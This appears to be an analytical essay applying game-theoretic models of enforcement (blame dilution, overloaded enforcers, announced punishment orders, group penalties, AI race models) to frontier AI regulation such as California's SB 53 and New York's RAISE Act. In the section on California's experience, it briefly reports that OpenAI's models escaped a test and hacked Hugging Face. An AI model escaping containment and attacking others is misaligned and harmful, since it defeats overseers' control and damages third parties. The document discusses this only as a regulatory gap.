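History therefore matters much more under swamping. Suppose the gain from violating rises to 3.5 for a while, so that everyone violates regardless of the risk. When the gain returns to 1, all ten keep violating, because an actor that complied alone would be 0.4 worse off. Under shared suspicion, violations would return to their old level once the gains returned to theirs.

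Blame dilution helps only actors whom the enforcer might confuse with the first violator, whereas swamping helps anyone policed by the same officials. For example, a wave of car thefts could help a fraudster whom nobody would suspect of stealing a car.

### How strong the feedback can be

In the ten-actor example, everyone has the same gain, so violations jump from none to ten. Tabarrok's *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (1997) describes a more gradual spread. In the model, people divide their time between crime and legal work, and the chance of punishment falls as total crime rises. If one person becomes keener on crime, the extra offences strain the police. This encourages others to offend, which strains the police further.

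Tabarrok worked out a case in which the total increase in crime is the first person's initial increase multiplied by the number of people. With ten people, an initial increase of one hour of crime grows to ten hours. The first person ends up adding about 1.8 hours, and each of the other nine adds about 0.9.

This multiplier assumes that each person adds a tenth of an hour of crime for every extra hour the others commit, which is close to the strongest response a stable equilibrium allows. If people respond half as strongly, the total increase is about 1.8 hours instead of ten. Tabarrok also noted that the public may pay for more enforcement as crime rises, which would weaken the feedback, but argued that this response tends to be slow.

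When there are two equilibria, a temporary crackdown can have a permanent effect. The governor of Indiana once sent state troopers into the city of Gary to control crime, and critics objected that the benefits would vanish when the troopers left. Tabarrok replied that crime might settle at a new, lower level, though he offered this only as a possibility. His other example is New York's subway, where cleaning graffiti from a few cars at a time failed but cleaning nearly all of them quickly had a lasting effect. The subway example supports the idea of two equilibria better than it supports swamping, since cleaning a car doesn't punish anyone.

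### What better information and lighter penalties can do

A regulator often has some idea of where to look before it starts an investigation. Bond and Hagerty (2009) include this in their model in *Preventing crime waves*. An enforcer oversees two actors but can investigate only one. It receives an imperfect signal of how serious each actor's conduct is and investigates the one that looks worse. The investigation then reveals the truth.

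Suppose the penalty is 100, and a lone offender looks worse than its compliant neighbour 90% of the time. An actor that offends alone expects a penalty of 90. If both offend equally, each has a 50% chance of being investigated and expects a penalty of 50. If the gain from offending is between 50 and 90, it is an equilibrium for both actors to comply and also for both to offend.

Better signals would raise the 90 towards 100, making compliance easier to sustain. They would not change the 50, because two equally guilty actors look equally bad however good the signals are. Better information can therefore help prevent a crime wave, but in this example it cannot end one that has already started.

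A lighter penalty for a lesser offence can sometimes give an actor a reason to switch from the serious one. Suppose the serious offence brings a gain of 55 and carries a penalty of 100, while the lesser one brings a gain of 27.5. When both actors commit the serious offence, each has an expected net gain of 5. If one switches to the lesser offence, its chance of investigation falls to 28%. If the penalty for the lesser offence is also 100, the expected penalty of 28 exceeds the gain, so the actor does better by not switching. If that penalty is 60, the expected penalty is about 17, and switching raises the actor's net gain to about 11.

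After the first actor switches, the other looks much worse by comparison and has a 72% chance of investigation, so it gives up the serious offence as well. The lesser offence is then no longer worthwhile either. If both actors commit it, each expects a penalty of 30 for a gain of 27.5, and an actor that commits it alone expects a penalty of more than 40. Both end up complying, even though the only change was a reduction in one penalty.

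The same reasoning led Bond and Hagerty to warn that extra investigators can sometimes increase serious crime. More capacity also makes the lesser offence riskier, so actors who would have settled for it may decide they might as well commit the serious one. An enforcer may do better to spend extra money on information rather than more investigators.

### An announced order of punishment

The enforcer can end full violation by temporarily adding capacity. In the ten-actor example, four punishments instead of two would raise the expected penalty at full violation to 1.2, so some actors would stop. The risk would then rise for the others until they stopped too. After that, the enforcer could send the extra staff elsewhere.

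Kleiman's more striking proposal needs no extra capacity. The enforcer numbers the ten actors from one to ten and announces that if more than two violate, it will punish those with the lowest numbers. Actors 1 and 2 would then be certain to be punished for violating, whatever the others do, so they comply. Actor 3 can see that they will comply and that it would therefore be punished if it violated, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each actor through actor 10, so the only equilibrium is full compliance, and the enforcer never has to punish anyone.

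Kleiman and Beau Kilmer developed this argument in a 2009 paper, which Kleiman summarised in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The post describes a game in which complying costs Al and Bob $10 each and the penalty for a violation is $15. The enforcer can punish only one of them per round. Al chooses first. If he violates, complying would cost Bob $10 and violating would cost him an expected $7.50, so Bob violates too. Al foresees this and violates, so each round ends with two violations and one punishment.

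If the enforcer announces that Al comes first, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator, so he complies too. Without an announced order, Al and Bob reason their way into the bad equilibrium, whereas the actors in the ten-actor example only risk landing in it. Al violates because he knows that Bob will then violate too.

The paper also used computer simulations with random variation to examine what happens over time, according to its abstract, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). Concentrating enforcement on some offenders first, then adding others as the first group began to comply, reduced violations with less punishment than spreading enforcement evenly. Warning offenders beforehand further reduced the punishment needed. These results assume that offenders respond well enough to the threat of punishment.

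An order has to be public, and each actor must be able to tell its place in it. Kleiman noted that starting with the lowest licence plate numbers would work as well as starting at the front of the car park, as long as drivers could work out the rule. The enforcer also has to carry out its threats, since a failed bluff makes the next warning less credible.

The order also depends on reliable attribution. Suppose the enforcer traces each violation to the right actor 80% of the time and otherwise blames one of the other nine at random. If those nine are all violating, actor 1 has about an 18% chance of punishment even when it complies, because the enforcer may blame it for one of their violations. Violating raises that chance to about 84%. This adds about 2 to actor 1's expected penalty, twice the gain of 1, so it still complies.

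At 50% accuracy, those chances become 40% and 70%. The added penalty is then only 0.9, so actor 1 violates and the chain of compliance never starts. So the remedy for swamping is least useful where shared suspicion is strongest.

Kleiman's practical examples avoid this problem. In HOPE, for example, a programme for enforcing probation rules, officers know whom they are supervising, and a failed drug test points to one person.

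A simulation by Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, found a similar limit in a different way. Four simulated actors, who learned from experience rather than by reasoning ahead, chose 200 times whether to violate. A violation saved 2 points, the fine was 3, and the enforcer could impose an average of one fine per round. The actors violated 79% of the time when the enforcer spread its fines evenly over the rounds, and 10% of the time when it used the same capacity to fine the first 200 violations.

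Erev and colleagues then made violations harder to detect and raised the fine to keep its expected value the same. When the enforcer detected 10% of violations, punishing the first ones reduced the violation rate only from 60% to 54%. The actors got away with so many early violations that they had little chance to learn that violating was a mistake.

### Could AI developers overload their regulators?

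Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which have similar requirements, take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

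New York allows 72 hours for such reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These regulators will oversee far fewer actors than a police force does, but even a few developers could overload a regulator, just as Al and Bob overload their enforcer. Suppose five developers answer to a regulator that can pursue one major case at a time, and the penalty is twice the gain from a violation. If two developers violate, each one's expected penalty equals the gain. If three do, the expected penalty is less than the gain.

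New York's enforcement capacity was small in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire little more than three months before the law was due to take effect. The cases may also be difficult, since an official may need to understand how a company trained and tested a model before deciding whether the company broke a rule.

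Developers that comply can also add to the enforcer's load. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Their Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify*, lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California has to make. An incident isn't necessarily a violation, but if the same officials handle both, many honest reports could leave them less time to pursue a developer that reports nothing.

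The case for overloading is strongest when the enforcement office is new, and it is a reasonable worry for the first year or two. Several developers could abandon a safety standard in the same month, each expecting the office to need much longer than a month to deal with any one of them.

The reply is that a large AI developer is much easier to keep track of than an illegally parked car. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's registration rule applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the state will have a list of them. A regulator can often return to a company's violation when staff become free, whereas a warden can't ticket a car that has already left. A delay would still help a developer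 that wanted only a few months' lead.

An enforcer's capacity can also grow. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate state office handles registration and incident reports, so a large increase in reports need not occupy the enforcement unit. Illinois will shift some of the work to outsiders by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

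Different enforcers can also pursue the same developer. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) describes growing budgets for state attorneys general, especially in California and New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states also exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

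The Federal Trade Commission has been using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. This suggests that an enforcer can investigate several leading developers at once, although an investigation isn't a punishment.

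The number of violations by large developers therefore seems unlikely to overwhelm enforcement for long, although a short period of overload is quite plausible. This argument is weaker for rules that apply to thousands of smaller companies or individual users. A voluntary training limit that names no adjudicator, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, has no enforcer to overload.

California's experience so far points to weaknesses other than overloaded enforcers. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. More investigators would not have fixed that gap in the law. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53,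 later asked the state to strengthen it.

Violations that the law does cover may go undetected. The advocacy group ARI complained, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says that late amendments also narrowed the range of employees the law protects when they speak out. If few violations reach the attorney general's office, it may have plenty of time to deal with them.

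The size of the fines may matter more than the number of staff. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than a day. If breaking a rule is worth more than the fine, even a lone developer that is certain to be caught gains by breaking it. In the ten-actor example, a penalty below 1 would remove the tipping point and leave full violation as the only equilibrium, even if the enforcer announced an order of punishment.

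Developers also risk lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation, and a regulator may be able to count one course of conduct as many violations. If the total losses do exceed the gain from a violation, announcing an order of investigation would suit this industry well. A regulator could say, for example, that it will first investigate breaches by the developers with the largest training runs. Smaller developers might then expect the leaders to comply, and know that they would be investigated next. Some might call this selective enforcement, so the regulator would need to base the order on something relevant to risk.

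Such an order would work best for duties where the violator is obvious, such as a registered developer's duty to publish a safety framework. But if stolen data turns up in a model that several companies helped to build, the regulator may not know which of them to pursue.

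## The view that violations can discourage one another

Shared suspicion and overloaded enforcers both make violations strategic complements. Enforcement can also make them strategic substitutes, so that one actor's violation discourages another's. This can happen when one violation makes the enforcer search harder for others, or when the enforcer penalises everyone once total violations get too high. An enforcer that commits in advance to punishing violations can at least weaken their tendency to encourage one another.

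### An enforcer that commits itself in advance

The enforcer in the model of shared suspicion chooses whom to punish only after seeing the evidence, when it is too late to prevent the violation. A committed enforcer chooses its rule beforehand, so it can consider the violations the rule will prevent. Baliga and colleagues describe two ways for a state to commit to a rule. Its military can publish a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or the government can authorise commanders to retaliate without asking civilian leaders first.

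With commitment, every suspect's violation rate falls or stays the same. The committed enforcer lowers its bar for punishing suspect i after signal s by an amount proportional to

f_i × (π_i^s − π_0^s) × l_i

The first factor, f_i, measures how likely suspect i's gain is to lie right at the cutoff, where slightly more punishment would change i's decision. The term in brackets is how much a violation by i raises the chance of the signal. The last factor, l_i, is the enforcer's loss from a violation by i, including the effects of any punishment that follows.

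Because of this last factor, the complementarity holds only in part. Suppose the enforcer loses 200 from a violation, recovers 40 by punishing the culprit, and loses another 60 by punishing an innocent suspect. After any violation, it punishes A and B with probability 0.5 each. Its expected loss from a violation by B is then 200 − 20 + 30, or 210. Now suppose A becomes more aggressive, and the enforcer responds by punishing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The expected loss from a violation by B rises to 200 − 12 + 42, or 230, because the enforcer is more likely to punish A by mistake and less likely to punish B. The enforcer therefore has more reason to deter B than before, which pushes B's probability of punishment back up.

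This offsets blame dilution but need not reverse it. In the simplified case with two suspects, an uninformative trace and gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, the uncommitted enforcer punishes each suspect half the time. Suppose the enforcer loses 1 from a violation and 1 from punishing an innocent suspect. Its best commitment is then to punish both suspects after every violation. No gain exceeds the penalty, which is now certain, so neither suspect violates and the enforcer never has to punish anyone.

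If suspect 1's gains then spread up to 2, suspect 1 violates half the time. The same commitment is still best for the enforcer, and suspect 2 still never violates. Without commitment, the same change raised suspect 2's rate from 0.50 to 0.56. Commitment removes the link between the suspects, but suspect 2's violations do not become less attractive. The rule is also very harsh, since the enforcer punishes suspect 2 for everything suspect 1 does.

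When temptations are larger, one suspect's temptation still affects how often the other violates. If both suspects' gains range up to 3, punishing both every time would hurt many innocent suspects and still leave most violations undeterred. The best commitment is to punish each suspect two-thirds of the time, and each then violates at a rate of 0.78. Doubling the range of suspect 1's gains raises suspect 2's rate slightly, to 0.79.

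These results assume that the enforcer revises its commitment when a suspect changes. If the enforcer instead fixed its schedule of punishments permanently, suspect 2's added risk from a violation would depend only on the evidence the violation left and the penalty attached to that evidence, regardless of what anyone thought of suspect 1.

A committed enforcer may punish more after some signals and less after others. Baliga and colleagues give an example with a single suspect whose gain from a violation is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. A weak signal appears a third of the time whether or not there was a violation. A strong signal appears half the time after a violation and a sixth of the time otherwise. The uncommitted enforcer punishes half the time after either signal. The committed enforcer ignores the weak signal and punishes three-quarters of the time after the strong one. A violation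 then raises the risk of punishment by 0.25, compared with about 0.17 without commitment, which is just enough to deter the suspect when its gain is low.

The paper therefore objects to a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who launched an attack, and as deterrence improves, a growing share of apparent attacks will be false alarms. The paper also advises concentrating on the suspects that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. A suspect is easy to deter if its violations are easy to trace, or if a little more punishment would dissuade it.

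An AI regulator that wanted to commit itself would have to publish which evidence leads to which penalty, and then give up the freedom to reconsider. California's SB 53 doesn't create that kind of commitment, since the attorney general can decide whether to sue. A law could instead automatically suspend the use of a model if its developer missed a required test, which would be fairly easy to defend because the culprit is obvious. But when several developers are suspects, the regulator would have to promise penalties on evidence that fits more than one of them, and courts may well refuse to enforce such a promise.

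A private enforcer has more freedom. A developer could announce, for example, that it will close every account in a group that appears to be copying its model, even if it can't tell which customer is responsible. The threat would work only if customers believed the developer would give up the revenue from the innocent accounts.

### Violations that put the enforcer on alert

An enforcer may also become more watchful after a violation. B's expected punishment for a violation is the chance that the enforcer notices it, multiplied by the chance that the enforcer then blames and punishes B. More violations by A can raise the first chance and lower the second. Whether B's expected punishment rises or falls depends on which chance changes by the larger proportion.

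Suppose A's violations raise the chance that violations are noticed from 0.30 to 0.50 and lower the chance that B is then blamed from 0.50 to 0.40. B's expected punishment rises from 0.15 to 0.20, so A's violations discourage B's, and the violations are substitutes. If the chance of being noticed rises only to 0.35, B's expected punishment falls to 0.14, and the violations are complements.

The next table shows how watchful the enforcer must become to keep B's expected punishment at 0.15 when the evidence fits A and B equally well.

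| A's rate relative to B's | Chance that the enforcer blames B | Chance of notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 times | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2 times | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 3 times | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 times | 0.17 | 0.90 |

If A violates six times as often as B, even an enforcer that noticed everything could not make up for the dilution.

Alarm is more likely to outweigh the dilution of suspicion when the evidence distinguishes well between suspects. If A's rate triples and the evidence favours B as the culprit by nine to one, suspicion of B falls only from 90% to 75%. A 20% increase in the chance of notice is enough to cancel that drop, whereas the chance would have to double if the evidence fitted both suspects equally well. A larger pool of suspects has a similar effect. If one of five identical suspects doubles its rate, the share of the blame falling on each of the others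 drops from 20% to about 17%, and a 20% increase in the chance of notice is again enough to cancel the drop.

Alarm most clearly discourages violations when they rise among all suspects. If every suspect's rate doubles, for example, their shares of the blame stay the same, so any increase in watchfulness raises the expected punishment for all of them.

However, alarm can improve detection only if the enforcer is missing some violations. An enforcer that already sees 90% of them can raise its chance of noticing one by at most a ninth, from 90% to 100%. Alarm therefore matters most for violations that are easy to hide, such as secretly training on a rival's data, and least for public acts, such as releasing a model without the agreed tests.

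Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime rates and expected sanctions*, found that a higher crime rate can raise or lower the punishment that offenders can expect, and that the size of this effect can vary widely. They built a model of deterrence that includes the effect.

More crime might make detection more likely. After a series of burglaries, neighbours watch the street more closely, the city may hire more detectives, and a detective who has solved one case may recognise the method in the next. But the burglaries also take up police time, as in the models of overloaded enforcers. An increase in crime could therefore raise the expected punishment while the police have time to spare and lower it once they don't.

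An alarmed enforcer can also make more mistakes. Suppose the chance of notice rises from 0.30 to 0.50, as before, but the enforcer also begins to see violations 20% of the time when there are none. If it punishes B after 40% of reports, whether true or false, B's own violation adds only (0.50 − 0.20) × 0.40, or 0.12, to B's chance of being punished. That is less than the original 0.15, so A's violations have made B's more attractive even though the enforcer catches more of them. Suspicion of B would probably also fall because some reports would now be false, which would lower the figure further.

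Better detection can also backfire by making culprits harder to identify, as in the example of Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia. An alert might avoid both problems if it makes the enforcer look harder at the same kind of evidence, but would not if it makes the enforcer act on rumours.

To discourage other developers in this way, an AI regulator would have to respond to one breach by searching for similar ones elsewhere. If it found that a developer had trained on stolen data, it could examine the training records of every developer with access to that data. It would need the legal power to demand those records, and developers would need to have kept them. The Federal Trade Commission's recent inquiry into several AI companies shows that a broad search is possible. The inquiry would discourage further violations in this way if one developer's breach had prompted it and the others knew that.

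One violation can discourage another only if the second developer learns, before making its own choice, that the regulator has become more watchful. If two developers break a training limit in the same week, neither has been able to react to an alarm raised by the other. A regulator that investigates quietly may catch more violators, but it won't deter the ones who don't know about the investigation.

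### A penalty triggered by the total

An enforcer that can't trace violations can sometimes measure their combined effect. Economists have studied this problem in water pollution, where many farms drain into the same stream. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Segerson (1985) proposed charging each farm based on the total pollution in the stream. Segerson published a journal article with the same title in 1988.

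In the proposal, the regulator sets a target for the pollution in the stream. If the measured level is above the target, each suspected polluter pays a tax proportional to the excess, plus a fixed penalty. If the level is below the target, each receives a credit proportional to the shortfall. The regulator can also use only the proportional tax and credit, or only the fixed penalty. It doesn't need to know how much any one farm discharged.

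The penalty for each farm depends on how much that farm can do to meet the target. Suppose that, at the level of clean-up the regulator wants, a little more would cost a farm $300 and raise the chance of meeting the target by two percentage points. A penalty of $15,000 gives the farm just enough reason to reach that level, because the extra clean-up reduces its expected penalty by 2% of $15,000, or $300. If ten farms split a single $15,000 penalty equally, a farm that did the extra clean-up would save itself only $30, so each would prefer to leave the work to the others. Segerson prevents this free-riding by making every farm pay its full penalty, even though the total paid may then exceed the damage.

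Under the scheme's proportional tax, an extra unit of pollution costs a farm the same amount whatever the others do, so the farms' choices are neither complements nor substitutes. Under the fixed penalty, a farm's choice matters only when total pollution is close to the target.

Suppose an enforcer oversees five actors and penalises all of them if at least three violate. An actor's own violation affects whether the penalty applies only if exactly two of the other four violate. If fewer do, the total stays below three either way, and if more do, all five are penalised regardless. The table shows the risk of the penalty when each of the other four violates independently at the same rate.

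| The others' violation rate | Risk if the actor complies | Risk if it violates | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

As the other actors' violation rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a violation becomes less attractive, so violations are substitutes. From 0.5 to 0.8 they are complements, because the actor will probably be penalized whatever it does and so has little reason to forgo the gain.

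If the gain from violating is a quarter of the penalty, this reversal can produce two outcomes. When each actor violates about 29% of the time, the added risk equals the gain. A small rise in violations then pushes the added risk above the gain, which brings the rate back down. But if the rate climbs above about 71%, the added risk falls below the gain again and everyone ends up violating. One large shock could therefore make a scheme that discourages violations start encouraging them.

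Full compliance is not an equilibrium in this example, because an actor can violate without risk if nobody else does. One stable arrangement is for exactly two actors to violate while the other three comply, since a third violation would trigger the penalty for all five. Each actor would like to be one of the two, so they may race to violate first.

Whether violations encourage or discourage one another depends on how many it takes to trigger the penalty. If a single violation is enough to penalise everyone, an actor's own choice matters only when all the others comply. The probability of this falls from 0.41 to 0.06 as the others' violation rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so violations are complements even when they are rare. This rule is the best at preventing a first violation, but it gives actors the least reason to avoid a second. If the enforcer waits until all five actors have violated,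 each actor's choice matters only when the other four violate. This becomes more likely as their violation rate rises, so violations are substitutes at every rate, but up to four actors can violate without being penalised.

Chance makes these thresholds less sharp. Rain can wash extra pollution into a stream, so a farm can't be sure that the total will stay below the target. Segerson therefore expects a farm to have some reason to clean up more, whatever the others do. Similarly, if a regulator sometimes miscounted violations, even the first violation would be risky.

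Regulators have, for example, limited the number of sea turtles that Hawaii's whole swordfish fleet may catch by accident. Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, explains that managers typically respond to a breach of a collective limit by closing the fishery, which hurts careful and careless crews alike. Regulators can also threaten a whole industry with costly rules if its combined performance doesn't improve. Segerson finds that such schemes can work, but that those with a threshold depend heavily on how members interact, because they may need to coordinate to reach the better outcome.

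*Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, a laboratory study by Segerson, Gregory Poe and others, tested two taxes on total pollution. Participants polluted by about the socially best amount when they could not communicate, and by considerably less when they could. Polluting less than the best amount is inefficient because clean-up is costly.

This makes sense if communication let the participants act as a group. Suppose each of five farms pays $10 for every extra unit of pollution in the stream. An extra unit costs a farm acting alone $10, but it costs five farms acting together $50, so the right tax for one case is badly wrong for the other. Millock and Salanié, in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, show that a regulator's options are severely limited when it doesn't know which case it faces. If it can pay to monitor individual polluters,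 they recommend a low group tax for those who cooperate and an individual tax for those who don't.

For AI, the enforcer would first need to measure the total number of violations without finding out who was responsible for each one. It might count the stolen datasets that turn up in public, or the serious incidents involving models whose origin nobody can establish. It would then need a penalty it could impose on every developer. Fining innocent companies would be hard to justify, but lawmakers could withdraw a shared privilege. They could promise to keep a release standard voluntary unless at least three of the five leading developers broke it within a year, in which case all five would have to obtain licences.

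That threat would probably work best when two developers had already broken the standard and a third was considering it. It would do little to stop the first breach and nothing to stop the fourth. The lawmakers would also have to want to carry out the threat, and developers that preferred a licensing system might welcome the penalty. Segerson's method for setting the penalties requires estimates of each member's costs and effect on the total, which AI regulators are unlikely to have for some time.

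### A conviction that needs two accusers

A threshold can also make one actor's own violations substitutes for each other. In Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, one potential offender has two opportunities to commit a crime. A different witness, who may also be the victim, observes each one and decides whether to accuse the offender. Let q(1,1) be the chance of conviction when both witnesses accuse, q(1,0) and q(0,1) the chance when only one does, and q(0,0) the chance when neither does. The test is

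Q = q(1,1) + q(0,0) − q(1,0) − q(0,1)

If Q is positive, the second accusation adds more to the chance of conviction than the first, and the two crimes are substitutes. They are complements if Q is negative and neither if Q is zero.

Suppose each of two witnesses makes an accusation 60% of the time after seeing a crime and 10% of the time after seeing nothing. A court convicts 40% of the time if both accuse the offender, and never otherwise, so Q is 0.4. The first crime raises the chance of conviction by 2 percentage points, and the second raises it by another 12. If the court instead convicted 20% of the time after one accusation and 40% after two, Q would be zero and each crime would add 10 points.

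Requiring two accusations therefore gives an offender a strong reason to stop at one crime. But it also makes the accusations less reliable. A witness who has seen a crime can infer that the other witness probably hasn't, and that the other is therefore unlikely to make an accusation. Accusers in the model risk retaliation or stigma, which is worse if the court acquits, so a real victim may stay silent. A witness who has seen nothing has more reason to expect the other to make an accusation too, which makes a false accusation more tempting.

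Pei and Strulovici find that each accusation reveals almost nothing when the gain from a crime is small compared with the punishment. If the judge convicts whenever the chance of at least one crime reaches 10%, the potential offender commits a crime slightly less than 10% of the time, and 90% of those convicted are innocent. Counting each accusation separately allows some offenders to commit two crimes, but it keeps the accusations informative.

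The better rule depends on how common false accusations are. If the legal system accepts that 10% of those it convicts are innocent, counting accusations separately leads to fewer crimes only when a witness is more than 5.5 times as likely to accuse someone as a person who saw nothing is. If it accepts 50%, the threshold falls to 1.5 times.

An AI regulator would create this effect if it acted against a developer only after two employees had reported separate breaches. A developer that had already skipped a safety test might then be more careful about using stolen data. But an employee who knew of just one breach would have less reason to risk their career by reporting it. The regulator could reduce this problem by protecting employees whose reports don't lead to a penalty.

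The same arithmetic works for two developers, A and B, if q is B's chance of punishment and the numbers in brackets show whether A and B violate. Suppose that when A complies, B's risk is 0 if B complies and 0.15 if B violates. When A violates, those risks rise to 0.05 and 0.25. B's violation then adds 0.20 to its risk instead of 0.15, so Q is 0.05 and A's violation discourages B. If B's risk when complying had instead risen to 0.15, B's violation would add only 0.10 and Q would be −0.05. A's violation would then encourage B, even though B faced more punishment than before. A regulator could easily cause this by treating every other developer as a suspect after one breach, unless it also clears those that have complied.

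## The view that AI developers follow rivals for competitive reasons

Suspicion, overload and alarm all affect developers through an enforcer, but a rival's violation can also affect them directly. A developer that follows a safety rule gives up some speed or revenue, and how much depends on what its rivals do. If one rival openly abandons the rule, developers that still follow it may lose customers, researchers and investors. They then have more reason to abandon it too, even though everyone knows who abandoned it first.

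People inside the industry describe this pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, was leaving Anthropic because he believed both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Coxon may be wrong about the balance of motives, but Anthropic has argued that it needs to be in front. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei conceded in reply that Anthropic could have handled this better, but maintained that its example raises standards far more effectively when it is at the frontier.

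### What a rival's violation does to the cost of restraint

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 5 while both follow a rule. If B alone breaks it, B earns 7, a gain of 2. If A alone breaks it, B's earnings fall to 2, and B can get back to 5 by breaking the rule as well, a gain of 3. The violations are complements because B gains more from breaking the rule when A has broken it too.

If every violator is certain to receive an added penalty of 2.5, B does better by complying while A complies, and by violating once A has violated. If both violate, each ends up with 2.5 instead of the 5 it had at the start. The violation spreads even though the enforcer identifies and punishes every violator.

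Competition can also discourage a developer from following a rival's violation. Suppose violating costs 1 and opens up a new market worth 4, say customers who want a model without a particular safeguard. A developer that violates alone gains 3. If both violate, they share the market and gain only 1 each, so the violations are substitutes. With the same penalty of 2.5, one developer violates and the other does better by holding back.

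| Certain penalty | Gain is 2 alone, 3 after the rival | Gain is 3 alone, 1 after the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both violate | Both violate |
| 1.5 | Both violate | One violates |
| 2.5 | Neither or both violate | One violates |
| 3.5 | Neither violates | Neither violates |

For the violations to be complements, B has to lose more than A gains, perhaps because investors desert a developer that has fallen behind. Losing market share to A isn't enough by itself. If B had lost only the 2 that A gained, its earnings would have fallen to 3, and copying A would then have raised them by 2, the same gain as from violating first.

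With more than two developers, sharing a market can even make violations substitutes. In the AI race modeled in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams divide a fixed market in proportion to their speed of development. Suppose there are five teams, skipping safety precautions doubles a team's speed, and nobody gets caught. The first team to skip them raises its market share from 20% to 33%. Once the other four have skipped them, the last team can raise its share from 11% to 20%, a smaller gain.

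So the pressure to follow a rival must often come from something other than market share. Race models suggest it can come from the risk of disaster.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

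A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team regards losing to a rival as being as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of causing a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

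s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

When there are two teams and μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team drops to 0.2 and the other stays at 0.5, the second team's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 25%, so a further cut in its own safety would do it only half as much harm as before. The benefit of extra speed also falls, but by less, so the second team's best reply is to cut its safety to 0.4. Cuts in safety are therefore complements, although, as with shared suspicion, the second team matches only part of the first team's change.

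Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Each team wins less often and so bears less of the risk it creates, but extra speed improves its chance of winning by as much as before. The next table shows the total risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
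| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The middle column equals 1 − 1/n, which was also the violation rate of n identical suspects when nobody could be identified from the trace. Each team in the race expects its recklessness to matter 1/n of the time, just as each violator under shared suspicion expected 1/n of the blame.

When everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 lets it choose a safety level of 0.3. At any higher level, the runner-up could win and still take some precautions, which it would prefer to losing. Only the gap to the runner-up matters, so a violation by a developer far behind should put little pressure on the leaders.

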